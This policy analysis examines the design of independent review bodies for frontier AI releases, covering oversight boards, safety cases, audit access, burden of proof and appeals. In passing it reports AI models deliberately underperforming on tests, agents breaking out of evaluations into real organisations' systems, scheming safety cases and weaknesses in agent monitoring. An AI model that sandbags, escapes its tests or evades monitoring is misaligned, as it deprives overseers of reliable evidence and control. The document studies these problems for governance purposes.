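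The removal rule protects members from outsiders but not from one another. On a five-member body, three members could remove a colleague just for disagreeing with them, because the term sheet does not require misconduct for removal. The term sheet also leaves open who would choose the first members. The institutional investment seat could also be hard to fill, because the largest funds are meant to answer the questions and a fund being judged can't have a seat.

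Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend, so they might profit if companies adopted their ideas. Readers can still assess the membership rules on their merits. The rules would need some changes for a body that reviewed models, because testing every new frontier model would take a large permanent staff, while reading written answers every six months is a part-time job.

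### Boards, committees and trusts that companies created

Several technology companies have already set up bodies to restrain themselves. Their experience gives some idea of which safeguards hold up under pressure.

| Body | Who can remove its members? | What can it stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Oversight Board | Trustees whom Meta selects, for a breach of the code of conduct | Meta's decisions to remove or keep individual posts |
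| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Presumably the board of OpenAI's nonprofit | The release of a model |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Whoever decides on renewal can drop a trustee after a year | Releases that Anthropic justifies mainly by pointing to competitors' models |
| Google's external advisory council | Google, which closed the whole council | Nothing |

Users of Facebook, Instagram and Threads can appeal to Meta's Oversight Board when they disagree with Meta's decision about a post. Meta chose the board's first co-chairs and then worked with them to select the other original members. Members now choose new members by majority vote, subject to formal appointment by the trustees. The board's charter (Oversight Board, 2023) sets staggered three-year terms, limits each member to three terms, and forbids removing a member over a decision about content.

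The separate bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025) leave a gap in that protection. Two-thirds of the board can vote to remove a member for breaching the code of conduct, subject to approval. But the managers of the company that administers the board can also remove a member for a breach on their own initiative, if the trustees consent. The managers and trustees are the same people, and Meta selects them. The code is broad enough to cover partisan criticism of an elected official, so trustees who wanted to remove a troublesome member might find a pretext.

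The code also treats any past or present job at Meta as a conflict of interest. That is manageable for a board that oversees one company, but an AI review body that applied the same rule to every leading developer would probably exclude too many of the people who know how to test frontier models.

Meta must carry out an Oversight Board ruling on a post within seven days, unless doing so would break the law. It does not have to adopt the board's policy recommendations, but it must respond to them publicly within 60 days. In a September 2026 ruling on deepfakes, for example, the board required Facebook to take down fakes of a councillor from Scotland and a Muslim campaigner, and made nine recommendations to Meta (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*).

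In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), who are both members of the board, count more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the board's count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part, but that figure doesn't show whether the ones it rejected were the important ones. In 2025 the board sharply criticised Meta for cutting back fact-checking in the United States but could do nothing more.

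The Oversight Board can make binding decisions about individual posts, but it can only advise Meta on policy for the whole platform. Meta can restore a post that it wrongly removed, and the mistake usually affects few people. Releasing an AI model is more like changing a platform-wide policy, so a reviewer of AI models would need binding power over that kind of decision.

The Oversight Board's future funding depends on Meta. The money Meta pays goes into an irrevocable trust, so Meta can't take it back, but it can decline to add more. Facebook's *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019) announced an initial commitment of $130 million, and Meta has now paid more than $280 million in total, according to Tolomia's *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (2026). In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*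 reported that Meta had cut its funding significantly, had signalled more cuts for 2027 and 2028, and might stop paying after that. Meta was also sending the board fewer cases.

In May Meta agreed to additional funding that would keep the Oversight Board running through 2028. heise online's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars* puts the amount at $13 million, less than half the $30 million a year that Meta promised as a minimum in 2024. The board has also tried to work with AI companies, but Tolomia reports that this would require changes to the board's legal documents and that Meta has not moved forward with them. Because the charter can't change without Meta's agreement, Meta can hold up the board's search for other clients while reducing its own payments.

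A founding member of the board argues in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* that relying on Meta's money has not compromised the board's independence, but that an industry-wide fund would be safer. The board's public criticism of Meta supports the claim that it is independent. Meta's cuts support the case for a wider fund, even if Meta made them only to save money for AI infrastructure.

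Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to create similar bodies with irrevocable funding and fixed, staggered terms. Meta's board has both, but its funding after 2028 is still uncertain. A company could end that uncertainty with an endowment, which would need to be $750 million to provide $30 million a year at a 4% return. That is a lot of money for a charity but little compared with AI companies' computing deals. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic made such deals worth up to $517 billion in eleven months.

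OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can delay launches, a power much closer to what a review body would need. Fortune (2024) reported that in September 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, left the committee and OpenAI gave it this authority. Before then, it could only make recommendations. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, leads the committee, which had four members at the time of an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2025).

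OpenAI's committee has used its authority to delay model releases, according to Kolter's testimony in the *Musk v. Altman* trial, cited by the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). Rosenbacke and colleagues regard a power to stop as a mere claim until it has been used or tested, and the committee meets that standard.

The committee acts for the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI's business. The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. This gives the committee some protection from executives who want to launch a product, although the committee remains part of the organisation it reviews. OpenAI doesn't publish the committee's decisions, so outsiders can't tell which models it delayed, for how long or why. They know about the delays because the committee's chair testified in a lawsuit.

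Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust influences the company mainly by appointing directors, and its appointees now hold a majority on the board. These directors could presumably replace a chief executive who ignored a serious danger. The trust has little direct control over individual releases. Under Anthropic's scaling policy, the chief executive and another officer usually make those decisions and inform the trust afterwards.

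Yoshino and Lemos call the trust innovative, but in July 2026 they criticised it for operating "in near-total opacity". Its governing agreement was not public, and few people understood the shareholders' powers to override the trust. Trustees serve one-year terms, so nobody has to prove misconduct to remove one who causes trouble. Their independence therefore depends heavily on who decides whether they stay. Longer terms and a published rule on when shareholders can intervene would help.

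**Google's external council.** In 2019 Google announced an eight-member council to advise it on AI ethics. Employees petitioned against two appointees, another member resigned in protest, and Google closed the council a week after announcing it. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a separate committee with enough time and expertise should choose a board's first members. Such a committee might have avoided the dispute, but Google could still have closed the council at any time.

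Advisers without formal powers can at least resign. In 2022, nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board. A mass resignation gets attention, but it leaves the company free to choose the replacements. Axon announced a new ethics council later that year to give feedback on a limited number of products.

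## Evidence and the standard of proof

Members of a review body will rarely test a model themselves. They will decide from a file compiled by the developer, the body's own staff and outside evaluators. The law that creates the body must therefore specify what belongs in the file, how far reviewers can examine the material behind it, and how strong the evidence must be before they may stop a release.

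### What belongs in the file

Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as finding a flaw in banking software and writing code to exploit it. Success is strong evidence that the model has the ability, but failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. The testers may have written poor prompts or left out tools that a real attacker would have, or the model may have underperformed on purpose.

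Safeguard tests measure whether filters, monitoring and access limits stop people from using a dangerous ability. One successful jailbreak proves that the protection can fail, but two hundred hours without one prove only that these testers didn't find a way through in that time. A public launch exposes the safeguards to millions of people with no deadline. The results also go out of date when a company relaxes a filter or connects a new tool. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues call this problem "configuration drift" in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

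Incident records cover what went wrong in training and real use, which tests can only imitate. But a short list of incidents may mean that nobody looked. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of their tests, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. It found three cases, later four, in which Claude models had got into real organisations' systems, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount. An incident record compiled before that search would presumably have listed none of them, so developers should also have to report how they searched and how much they covered.

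The file should also include dissenting views from staff and evaluators, since even a mistaken objection can help members decide what to examine. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to record objections before the decision, along with how each was handled, because an objection recorded afterwards cannot affect it. They would keep objectors' names out of the public summary so that junior employees can object safely. If nobody objects, the body could appoint someone to argue against release, as the Catholic Church did for four centuries by paying an official to argue against candidates for sainthood.

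### Safety cases

A safety case uses this evidence in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and engineers are supposed to maintain the safety case from the start of development until they retire the system.

Suppose a developer claims that its hosted model won't help a novice make a pathogen. Its evidence might be an experiment in which novices using the model did no better than novices using a search engine. The step from evidence to claim rests on an assumption, called a warrant, that the novices in the experiment resemble people who would actually try to make a pathogen. A defeater is anything that would undo the argument, such as a way to get past the model's filter by splitting a question into harmless-looking pieces.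 The developer should list the defeaters it knows about and explain why the claim still holds despite them.

A safety case also has to name the decision it supports. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked case for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. The decision was whether to fund further work, so its argument is only that the company could show the agent to be safe once it had built certain controls. A reviewer who treated the case as grounds for launching the agent would be misreading it.

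Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly working against its developers' intentions. The company reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to do so, and that tests indicated Gemini fell short. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent three months checking this argument. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, they judged the tests to be moderate evidence that the model could not reliably do the tasks tested, but only weak evidence that it lacked the same abilities in real use.

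They also doubted that severe harm requires stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more, though nobody had hidden anything. Their other main example, a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million, is less convincing because it falls short of their own threshold for severe harm, $1 billion in losses.

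The reviewers had to choose that figure because Google DeepMind had not defined severe harm. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, or whether the company had used the safety case to decide anything. Judging the safety case by the standard of a launch decision may be harsh if Google DeepMind meant it as research. The company did publish an argument clear enough for outsiders to challenge, which few developers have done.

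*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats whether safety cases suit such a fast-changing technology as an open question. Review time is certainly a problem. Barrett and colleagues needed about four person-months for one round of comments, so a 30-day review would need about four people working full-time on this document alone. That would leave no time for the developer to reply and the reviewers to look again.

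### How far reviewers can see

The narrowest form of access lets reviewers query the model as a customer would. They learn more from a version without filters, which developers often give CAISI. With logs and internal records, reviewers can check that the company ran the tests it describes and reported all the results. With the weights, they can study what happens inside the model and retrain it to check for hidden abilities. Interviews with staff can reveal how the company makes decisions, which may differ from its written policy.

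Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators could only send queries. They propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Main access | Time and rough cost | What auditors could detect | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Queries to several versions, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Abilities that take skill to draw out; anything the company conceals |
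| 2. Moderate | Some model internals, logs, computing records, safety cases and staff interviews | Months; $1 million or more | Sloppy practice and cherry-picked results | Problems in systems they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Weights and any record, system or relevant employee | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
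| 4. Very high | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of evading detection |

They recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered the upper two levels not yet feasible. They admit that the costs are loose guesses, and several of them work for organisations that assess models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in more auditing. But they are unusually frank in the last column about what an audit can miss. If a first-level auditor reports finding no evidence of a dangerous ability in three weeks of queries, a company that shortens this to "independent experts found our model safe" is claiming far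 more than the auditor did.

The timing of an evaluation matters as much as its depth. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before launch could not have caught the OpenAI incident, which began much earlier in development.

### Outside assessments in 2026

A few evaluators now work inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like" access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of these pilots.

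METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the most extensive results so far, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises them. Bot Mutiny also reports on an earlier exercise at OpenAI by METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group.

| Assessment | Access | Time and staff | Findings |
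|---|---|---|---|
| METR on the pace of AI research at Anthropic | Internal data and about 15 staff interviews | 11 weeks; equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff | Models probably improving about twice as fast as before |
| METR and Redwood Research on OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents | An exercise inside the company | 3 weeks | Vulnerabilities in the monitoring system |
| Barrett and colleagues on Google DeepMind's safety case | Published documents and brief contact with the company | 3 months; six people, one day a week | Weak evidence for the claims that matter in real use |
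| Apollo Research on whether OpenAI's models subvert controls | Selected models, training data, records and staff | 4 months; six people | Two reports planned |
| Transluce on OpenAI's internal alignment tests | On-site work | 6 weeks | Public findings planned |

METR's estimate for Anthropic is uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. Outsiders can do little to narrow that range because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR was allowed to say that its conclusions depended on redacted material and to describe in general terms what was missing. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion.

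An earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had the opposite problem. It relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic redacted nothing, though it could have vetoed publication. Two cases don't prove a pattern, but a company will naturally want to hide more from the public when evaluators have seen more. A review body with legal powers could read the redacted evidence itself, so its members, unlike the public, would not have to rely on the evaluator's account.

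OpenAI's terms are stricter in one respect. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI can also ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI from an employee's faulty memory, but it also lets the company decline to confirm an awkward truth. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports the same complaint from safety researchers.

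### Setting the pass mark before the test

Medical researchers register in advance what will count as success in a trial. Otherwise, Rosenbacke and colleagues say, the standard for passing changes to fit the result. For AI models, they want an independent body, rather than the developer, to define what counts as a completed review before it starts.

Choosing a numerical threshold in advance may not be enough. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was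 low but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

When a measurement falls close to a legal threshold, the result can depend on the method used. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores were growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If a law required extra safeguards at a factor of two, the company would avoid them under the central estimate but not under the upper end of the interval. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

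The body should therefore also set the tools and number of attempts that testers will use, the formula, and what happens when the margin of error includes the threshold. It also needs a rule for missing answers. In reviewing an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing survey response as negative.

Rigid criteria may not cover dangers that nobody foresaw. Reviewers could add tests during a review if they reported them separately and explained why. The threshold for passing can be public even if the tests are secret, as they eventually would be under Hassabis's plan. It would also help if the people who set the standard were not the ones who applied it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the June executive order for giving both jobs to the director of the NSA.

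### Who has to prove what

A law can require the developer to show that a model is safe, or the review body to show that it is dangerous. The developer can produce evidence most easily because it has the model, the data and most of the experts. Outsiders would often lack the means to prove danger. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, points out that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, and that drug companies must run clinical trials under a framework set by the regulator. Sexton would bar the release of any model that failed a mandatory review.

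Drug approval is only partly comparable to the review of AI models. A clinical trial tests one drug for one condition, while people use a frontier model for almost anything, and no developer can prove that every use is safe. If developers had to prove safety, a hostile reviewer could always ask for one more test. Requiring the review body to prove danger would prevent that, but it would also reward developers for not running tests that might reveal problems.

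METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows how much the choice of evidence can matter. Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4.6 model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, relying partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and poorly framed. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed in the end because of its own tests, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field of research since its release.

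If Anthropic had borne the burden of proof, that report would not have met it, even though METR thought the report's conclusion was correct. A review body that needed to prove danger would have had to allow the release. Some of the reassuring evidence existed only because people were already using the model, which is a good argument for releasing models in stages and using evidence from the early stages to assess the later ones.

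### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a review body believes that 2% of models like the one it is considering are seriously dangerous. Its test catches 90% of dangerous models but also wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. All these figures are invented. Out of 10,000 such models, the results would be:

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail the test | 180 | 980 | 1,160 | 15.5% |
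| Pass the test | 20 | 8,820 | 8,840 | 0.23% |
| All models | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 | 2% |

A model that fails is nearly eight times as likely to be dangerous as the body first thought, but it is still probably safe. Safe models are so much more common than dangerous ones that false alarms outnumber correct ones by more than five to one.

A pass is very reassuring here, but only because the test catches 90% of dangerous models. If testers had just a few days and could only send queries, they might catch 30%, and a pass would lower the probability of danger only from 2% to about 1.6%.

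To decide whether 15.5% is enough to justify a stop, the body has to compare two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *C* the cost of stopping a safe model, and *L* the loss from releasing a dangerous one. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, because the cost is wasted only if the model is safe. Releasing has an expected loss of *pL*. Stopping is the better choice when

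*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*C* + *L*) > *C*, so the body should stop the model when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Suppose that stopping a safe model would cost $1 billion and releasing a dangerous one would cost $99 billion. The body should then stop any model with more than a 1% probability of being dangerous. For a model that has failed the test, that probability is about 15.5%, so releasing it has an expected loss of about $15.4 billion, compared with $845 million for stopping it. If a dangerous release would cost only $4 billion, the threshold would be 20%. Releasing the same model would then have an expected loss of about $621 million, which is less than the expected loss from stopping it, so the body should allow the release despite the failed test.

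The threshold also determines who effectively has the burden of proof. Before any test, the probability of danger is 2%. Under the 1% threshold, the body should therefore hold the model back until the developer produces reassuring evidence. Under the 20% threshold, it should allow the release unless someone produces evidence of danger.

In practice people would dispute every number. Nobody has a large collection of similar models with known outcomes from which to calculate the 2%. If the true figure were 0.1%, a failed test would raise the probability to only 0.9%, too low to justify a stop even at the 1% threshold. If it were 10%, a failed test would raise the probability to 50%, high enough to justify a stop under either threshold. The test's accuracy is uncertain too, because evaluators have no set of known catastrophic models to try it on.

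The losses are at least as hard to agree on, since they include deaths on one side and perhaps delayed medical research on the other. A developer and a hospital could reasonably want different thresholds, because the developer bears much of the loss from a stop while others may bear most of the loss from a dangerous release. The threshold also rises if a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, because stopping this one then prevents less harm, which lowers *L*.

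Members can use the formula to find out which of these disagreements could change the decision, but not to settle them. They could write down a plausible range for each number and check whether the decision changes within it. If it does, they have to use their judgement, and a better test may be worth a short delay.

### Standards for release, suspension and recall

Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true. If a review body applied this standard to the claim that a model is dangerous, the threshold would be 50%. That makes sense only if stopping a safe model is as bad as releasing a dangerous one, and few people would accept that the two are equally bad when the danger is a possible catastrophe. The law could keep the standard but change what the body has to prove, for example that the risk more likely than not exceeds 1%.

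The threshold should also depend on the decision. Before a first release, no customer relies on the model, so a short delay does relatively little harm, and the review body can reasonably expect the developer to supply a complete file and answer known objections. As with missed deadlines, the body could accept more risk from a hosted model than from downloadable weights.

A short emergency suspension costs little, but it prevents only the harm that would have happened while it was in force. Suppose a three-day suspension costs $20 million and an attack during that time could cause $2 billion in damage. The suspension is then justified if the probability of an attack in those three days is above about 1%, and one independent tester reproducing the attack might be enough evidence. If the danger would take months to develop, a three-day suspension would prevent almost nothing, and the body should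 investigate first. Rosenbacke and colleagues would allow a short emergency stop that only the independent body could extend.

A lasting recall should require stronger evidence than a temporary suspension. It disrupts customers more, because they have built the model into their work. The body also has time to repeat the test with different methods, hear the developer's answer and check whether other available models can do the same thing. It should have to prove its case before the suspension runs out. If it cannot, customers should get the model back.

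## Notice, reasons and appeal

Suppose a review body is about to refuse a launch because its testers got a model to write working attacks on payment software. The developer thinks the testers had turned off a filter that customers can't turn off. The developer needs a chance to point this out before the decision and, if the body still refuses, someone else to appeal to. The federal reviews of 2026 had no published route for either. But every extra stage takes time, and meanwhile a safe model may sit unused or a dangerous one may stay in use.

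### Notice and reply

The body should first send the developer a provisional finding, which is a draft decision, along with the evidence. The draft would state the model version, the published standard it failed, the test results and the order the body intends to make.

A dispute over defence contracts shows how valuable an early reply can be. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred it from defence work, after the company refused to let the military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon's whole rationale was a four-page memo. The main concern was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

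In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a federal court in northern California found that Anthropic can do neither once a model is running on the Pentagon's systems, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. Anthropic could easily have explained this, but it learned the factual basis for the label only during the lawsuit. The judge ruled in August that the government should have heard Anthropic's reply before acting, since it had shown no urgency.

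The court applied a Supreme Court test from 1976 and weighed three things: how much the company stood to lose, how likely a mistake was and how far a better procedure would reduce that likelihood, and how much the procedure would burden the government. Under this test, a developer should nearly always get to reply before an ordinary refusal. The developer can lose a great deal from a refusal, AI testing is new enough for mistakes to be common, and waiting ten days for a reply does the public little harm while the model is unreleased. The situation is different when an attack already works on a popular hosted model, because the public is exposed while the body waits.

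A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on a parallel designation under another statute. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), it held 2–1 that Anthropic had received due process, because the Pentagon notified it promptly after the decision and then let it contest the exclusion. The statute normally requires notice before the decision, but an agency may delay it for an urgent national security interest. By Anthropic's account, the notice arrived on 4 March and the written determination on 19 March.

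Both cases concerned what the government buys. A body that stops a company from selling to everyone else restricts the company more, so courts might hold that body to stricter requirements. Still, a law creating such a body should define the emergencies that justify acting before the usual procedures, because judges evidently disagree about them.

The developer also needs to see the evidence. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled for Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. According to the Chinese news site Guancha, the court found that the Pentagon should have given Hesai notice, the unclassified material it meant to rely on and a chance to answer (观察者网, *一审判决被推翻！禾赛科技告赢美国国防部*, 2026). The government argued that the omission was harmless, but the court refused to assume that a reply would have made no difference.

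After the reply, the body should publish, or at least deliver, written reasons that answer the developer's main objections, identify the decisive evidence, and explain what change to the model would lead to a different result. Without reasons, a developer has to guess what to fix and a judge has little to review. The D.C. Circuit partly overturned a ruling against the drone maker DJI because the Pentagon had not publicly given a rationale for part of its decision, according to Law360's *Drone-Maker Gets Partial Do-Over In Chinese Gov't Ties Suit*.

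### Two timetables

An emergency stop has to take effect before the developer can reply, so the later stages must follow within hours. An ordinary refusal can wait until the developer has replied. The periods below are one workable arrangement, built around the 72-hour limit ARI proposes for emergency orders.

| Stage | Emergency stop of a hosted model | Ordinary refusal before release |
|---|---|---|
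| Notice | Hour 0, with the stop already in force | Day 0, as a provisional finding |
| Access to the evidence | Hour 12 | Day 0 |
| Developer's reply | Hour 36 | Day 10 |
| Written reasons | Hour 0 in brief, hour 60 in full | Day 15 |
| Reconsideration by new reviewers | Hour 60 | Day 30 |
| Independent appeal on the facts | Day 45 | Day 75 |
| Court | Application by hour 72, ruling on an extension by day 10 | After the independent appeal |

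The stop lapses if either the body or the court misses its deadline.

American aviation law already sets deadlines about this short for emergency appeals. When the FAA suspends a pilot's or an airline's certificate in an emergency, the holder has 48 hours to ask a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, to review whether there is an emergency. The board must answer within five days and decide the whole appeal within 60. An AI case may involve harder science, but the early decision is similarly narrow, because it only concerns whether the danger is too urgent to wait for the full appeal.

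To reach a final decision on a refusal within a 30-day review, the body would have to send its provisional finding by the fifteenth day of testing. If it could not test properly in two weeks, it would be better for the law to allow a longer review than to remove the chance to reply to the finding.

Ordinary litigation is much slower. Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for review on 9 March (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*) and waited 200 days for a ruling. Hesai won a new hearing more than two and a half years after the Pentagon listed it. Rulings in specialist appeals can also come too late. By August 2026, when the SEC upheld a clearing agency's decision to cut off a brokerage firm but cancelled the firm's fine, the firm was defunct (Law360, *SEC Scraps Broker's Fine But Backs Trade-Clearing Ban*).

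Developers should therefore be able to skip the internal stages when a stop is already in force. Law360's *SEC's Peirce Says Trade Suspension Appeals Belong In Court* reports a similar view from SEC commissioner Hester Peirce, who thinks companies whose trading has been suspended can go directly to an appeals court. She took this position in June, when the commission refused to end a suspension dating from the COVID pandemic.

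### Who hears the appeal

In a reconsideration, people within the review body who had no part in the original decision examine it again. This takes few resources and catches plain mistakes, such as testing the wrong version of a model. It works less well when the mistake is a policy that everyone in the body accepts.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies heavily on supervisors to review disputed decisions. A drug company that disputes a scientific decision can appeal to the supervisor of the official who made it, and then further up the chain. The supervisors know the science and can act quickly, but they may have approved the approach the company is disputing. An AI body could copy this quick review, but it would need someone outside the chain of command to hear the next appeal.

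FINRA, the brokers' regulator on which Hassabis modelled his proposed Standards Body, has more stages. FINRA's rule *9311. Appeal by Any Party; Cross-Appeal* gives both the firm and FINRA's enforcement department 25 days after a hearing panel's decision to appeal to an internal body, the National Adjudicatory Council. The council can reject or change the penalty, including by raising it. The firm can then appeal to the SEC, which judges the facts again on the existing record, and finally to a federal appeals court, which must accept the SEC's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them.

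By the time a judge sees the case, specialists have examined the facts three times. That division of labour seems right for AI too, because few judges could tell a sound jailbreak test from a poor one. The rule that lets enforcement staff appeal would also be worth copying. If senior members approved a model over their testers' objections, the testers could ask an independent panel to review the decision.

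FINRA's system is more open to legal challenge where it imposes fines. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that a defendant has a right to a jury when the SEC seeks civil penalties for fraud. In June 2026 an appeals court rejected a firm owner's claim that FINRA had no power over him, but raised doubts about penalty cases without juries, according to InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026). An American AI body might therefore have to sue to collect some fines. An order that only withdraws a dangerous model is less vulnerable to this objection because it imposes no financial penalty.

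In the European Union, companies can appeal certain decisions of the European Chemicals Agency to its Board of Appeal, which is something between an internal review and a court. Board members may do no other work for the agency. The board has technical and legal members, and it can make any decision the agency could have made or send the case back. A company that loses can take the case to the EU's General Court.

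The AI Act created no board of appeal for the European Commission's decisions about general-purpose models. A developer that received a recall order would have to challenge it directly in the EU courts, which review fines in full but are usually cautious about overruling complex technical judgements. A small board with its own testers would fill this gap, as long as the Commission could not remove the board's members.

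American export controls provide much weaker protection. The export control law of 2018 exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a federal agency. Companies can ask the under secretary who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security to reconsider some decisions. But Commerce Secretary Lutnick signed the June letter that stopped Fable and Mythos, so an internal appeal would have meant asking his subordinate to overrule him.

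Courts can still decide whether officials went beyond the law or violated the Constitution. Lawfare cites *Webster v. Doe*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision that lets courts hear constitutional claims despite a ban on judicial review, unless Congress clearly rules those claims out. That rule would help a developer punished for its political views but would do little for one whose only complaint is that the testers got the science wrong.

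De Mooy regards the appeal rights proposed for AI developers as the minimum that companies already have in pharmaceuticals, aviation and export controls. The comparison is fair for aviation, where a separate agency hears appeals. It overstates companies' rights in pharmaceuticals and especially in export controls, where a company has to go to court to get a review from outside the agency or department that made the decision.

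### Facts, law and new evidence

An appeal panel can judge the facts afresh or only check whether the decision was lawful. Suppose the testers report that a model wrote a working attack in eight of 50 attempts, and the developer says five of the successes came from code the testers had supplied. A panel judging afresh would examine the transcripts and decide whether eight, three or some other number was right. A panel checking only legality would ask whether the review body had considered the objection and had a reasonable basis for its answer. It could uphold a refusal to approve the release even if it suspected the developer was right.

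It makes more sense for the independent panel to judge the case afresh, because otherwise nobody outside the review body would check the science. The court can then concentrate on the law. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2024, American courts have decided for themselves what statutes mean, but they generally defer more to agencies on technical facts.

New evidence is harder to handle on appeal. A developer that could add anything might hold back its best tests until it had seen the body's case, but a complete ban would make the panel ignore a bug in the testing software discovered a week after the decision. FINRA admits new evidence if it matters and the party has a good reason for not producing it sooner. The FDA sends new data back to the officials who made the original decision, which keeps supervisors from running a second scientific review but can send a company back to the same officials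 repeatedly.

The review body should test a repaired model separately, under a short deadline, while any appeal of the original decision continues. The developer could then fix the model without giving up its argument that the model was never broken. In June, for example, while its models were offline, Anthropic trained a new filter that changed what Fable would do. An appeal of the original decision could not settle whether that filter worked.

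Hesai won its case but stayed on the Pentagon's list because the court sent the matter back without cancelling the listing. A second hearing with the ban still in place could be almost worthless for a frontier model that might be obsolete in a year. If an appeal panel finds that the procedure was unfair but the danger is real, it could keep the ban in force for 14 days while the review body repeats the procedure, and let the ban lapse if the body misses the deadline.

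| Choice | What the developer gains | What the public risks |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh judgement of the facts | A real chance to correct the testers | A less experienced panel may clear a dangerous model |
| Review for legality only | Protection from unlawful procedure, but not from bad science | A mistaken refusal may keep a useful model away |
| Free use of new evidence | A chance to repair a weak file | Developers may hold evidence back and prolong the case |
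| New evidence only for good reason | A quicker decision | The panel may miss something important |
| Panel makes the final decision | A quick way back to the market | Nobody retests the model before it returns |
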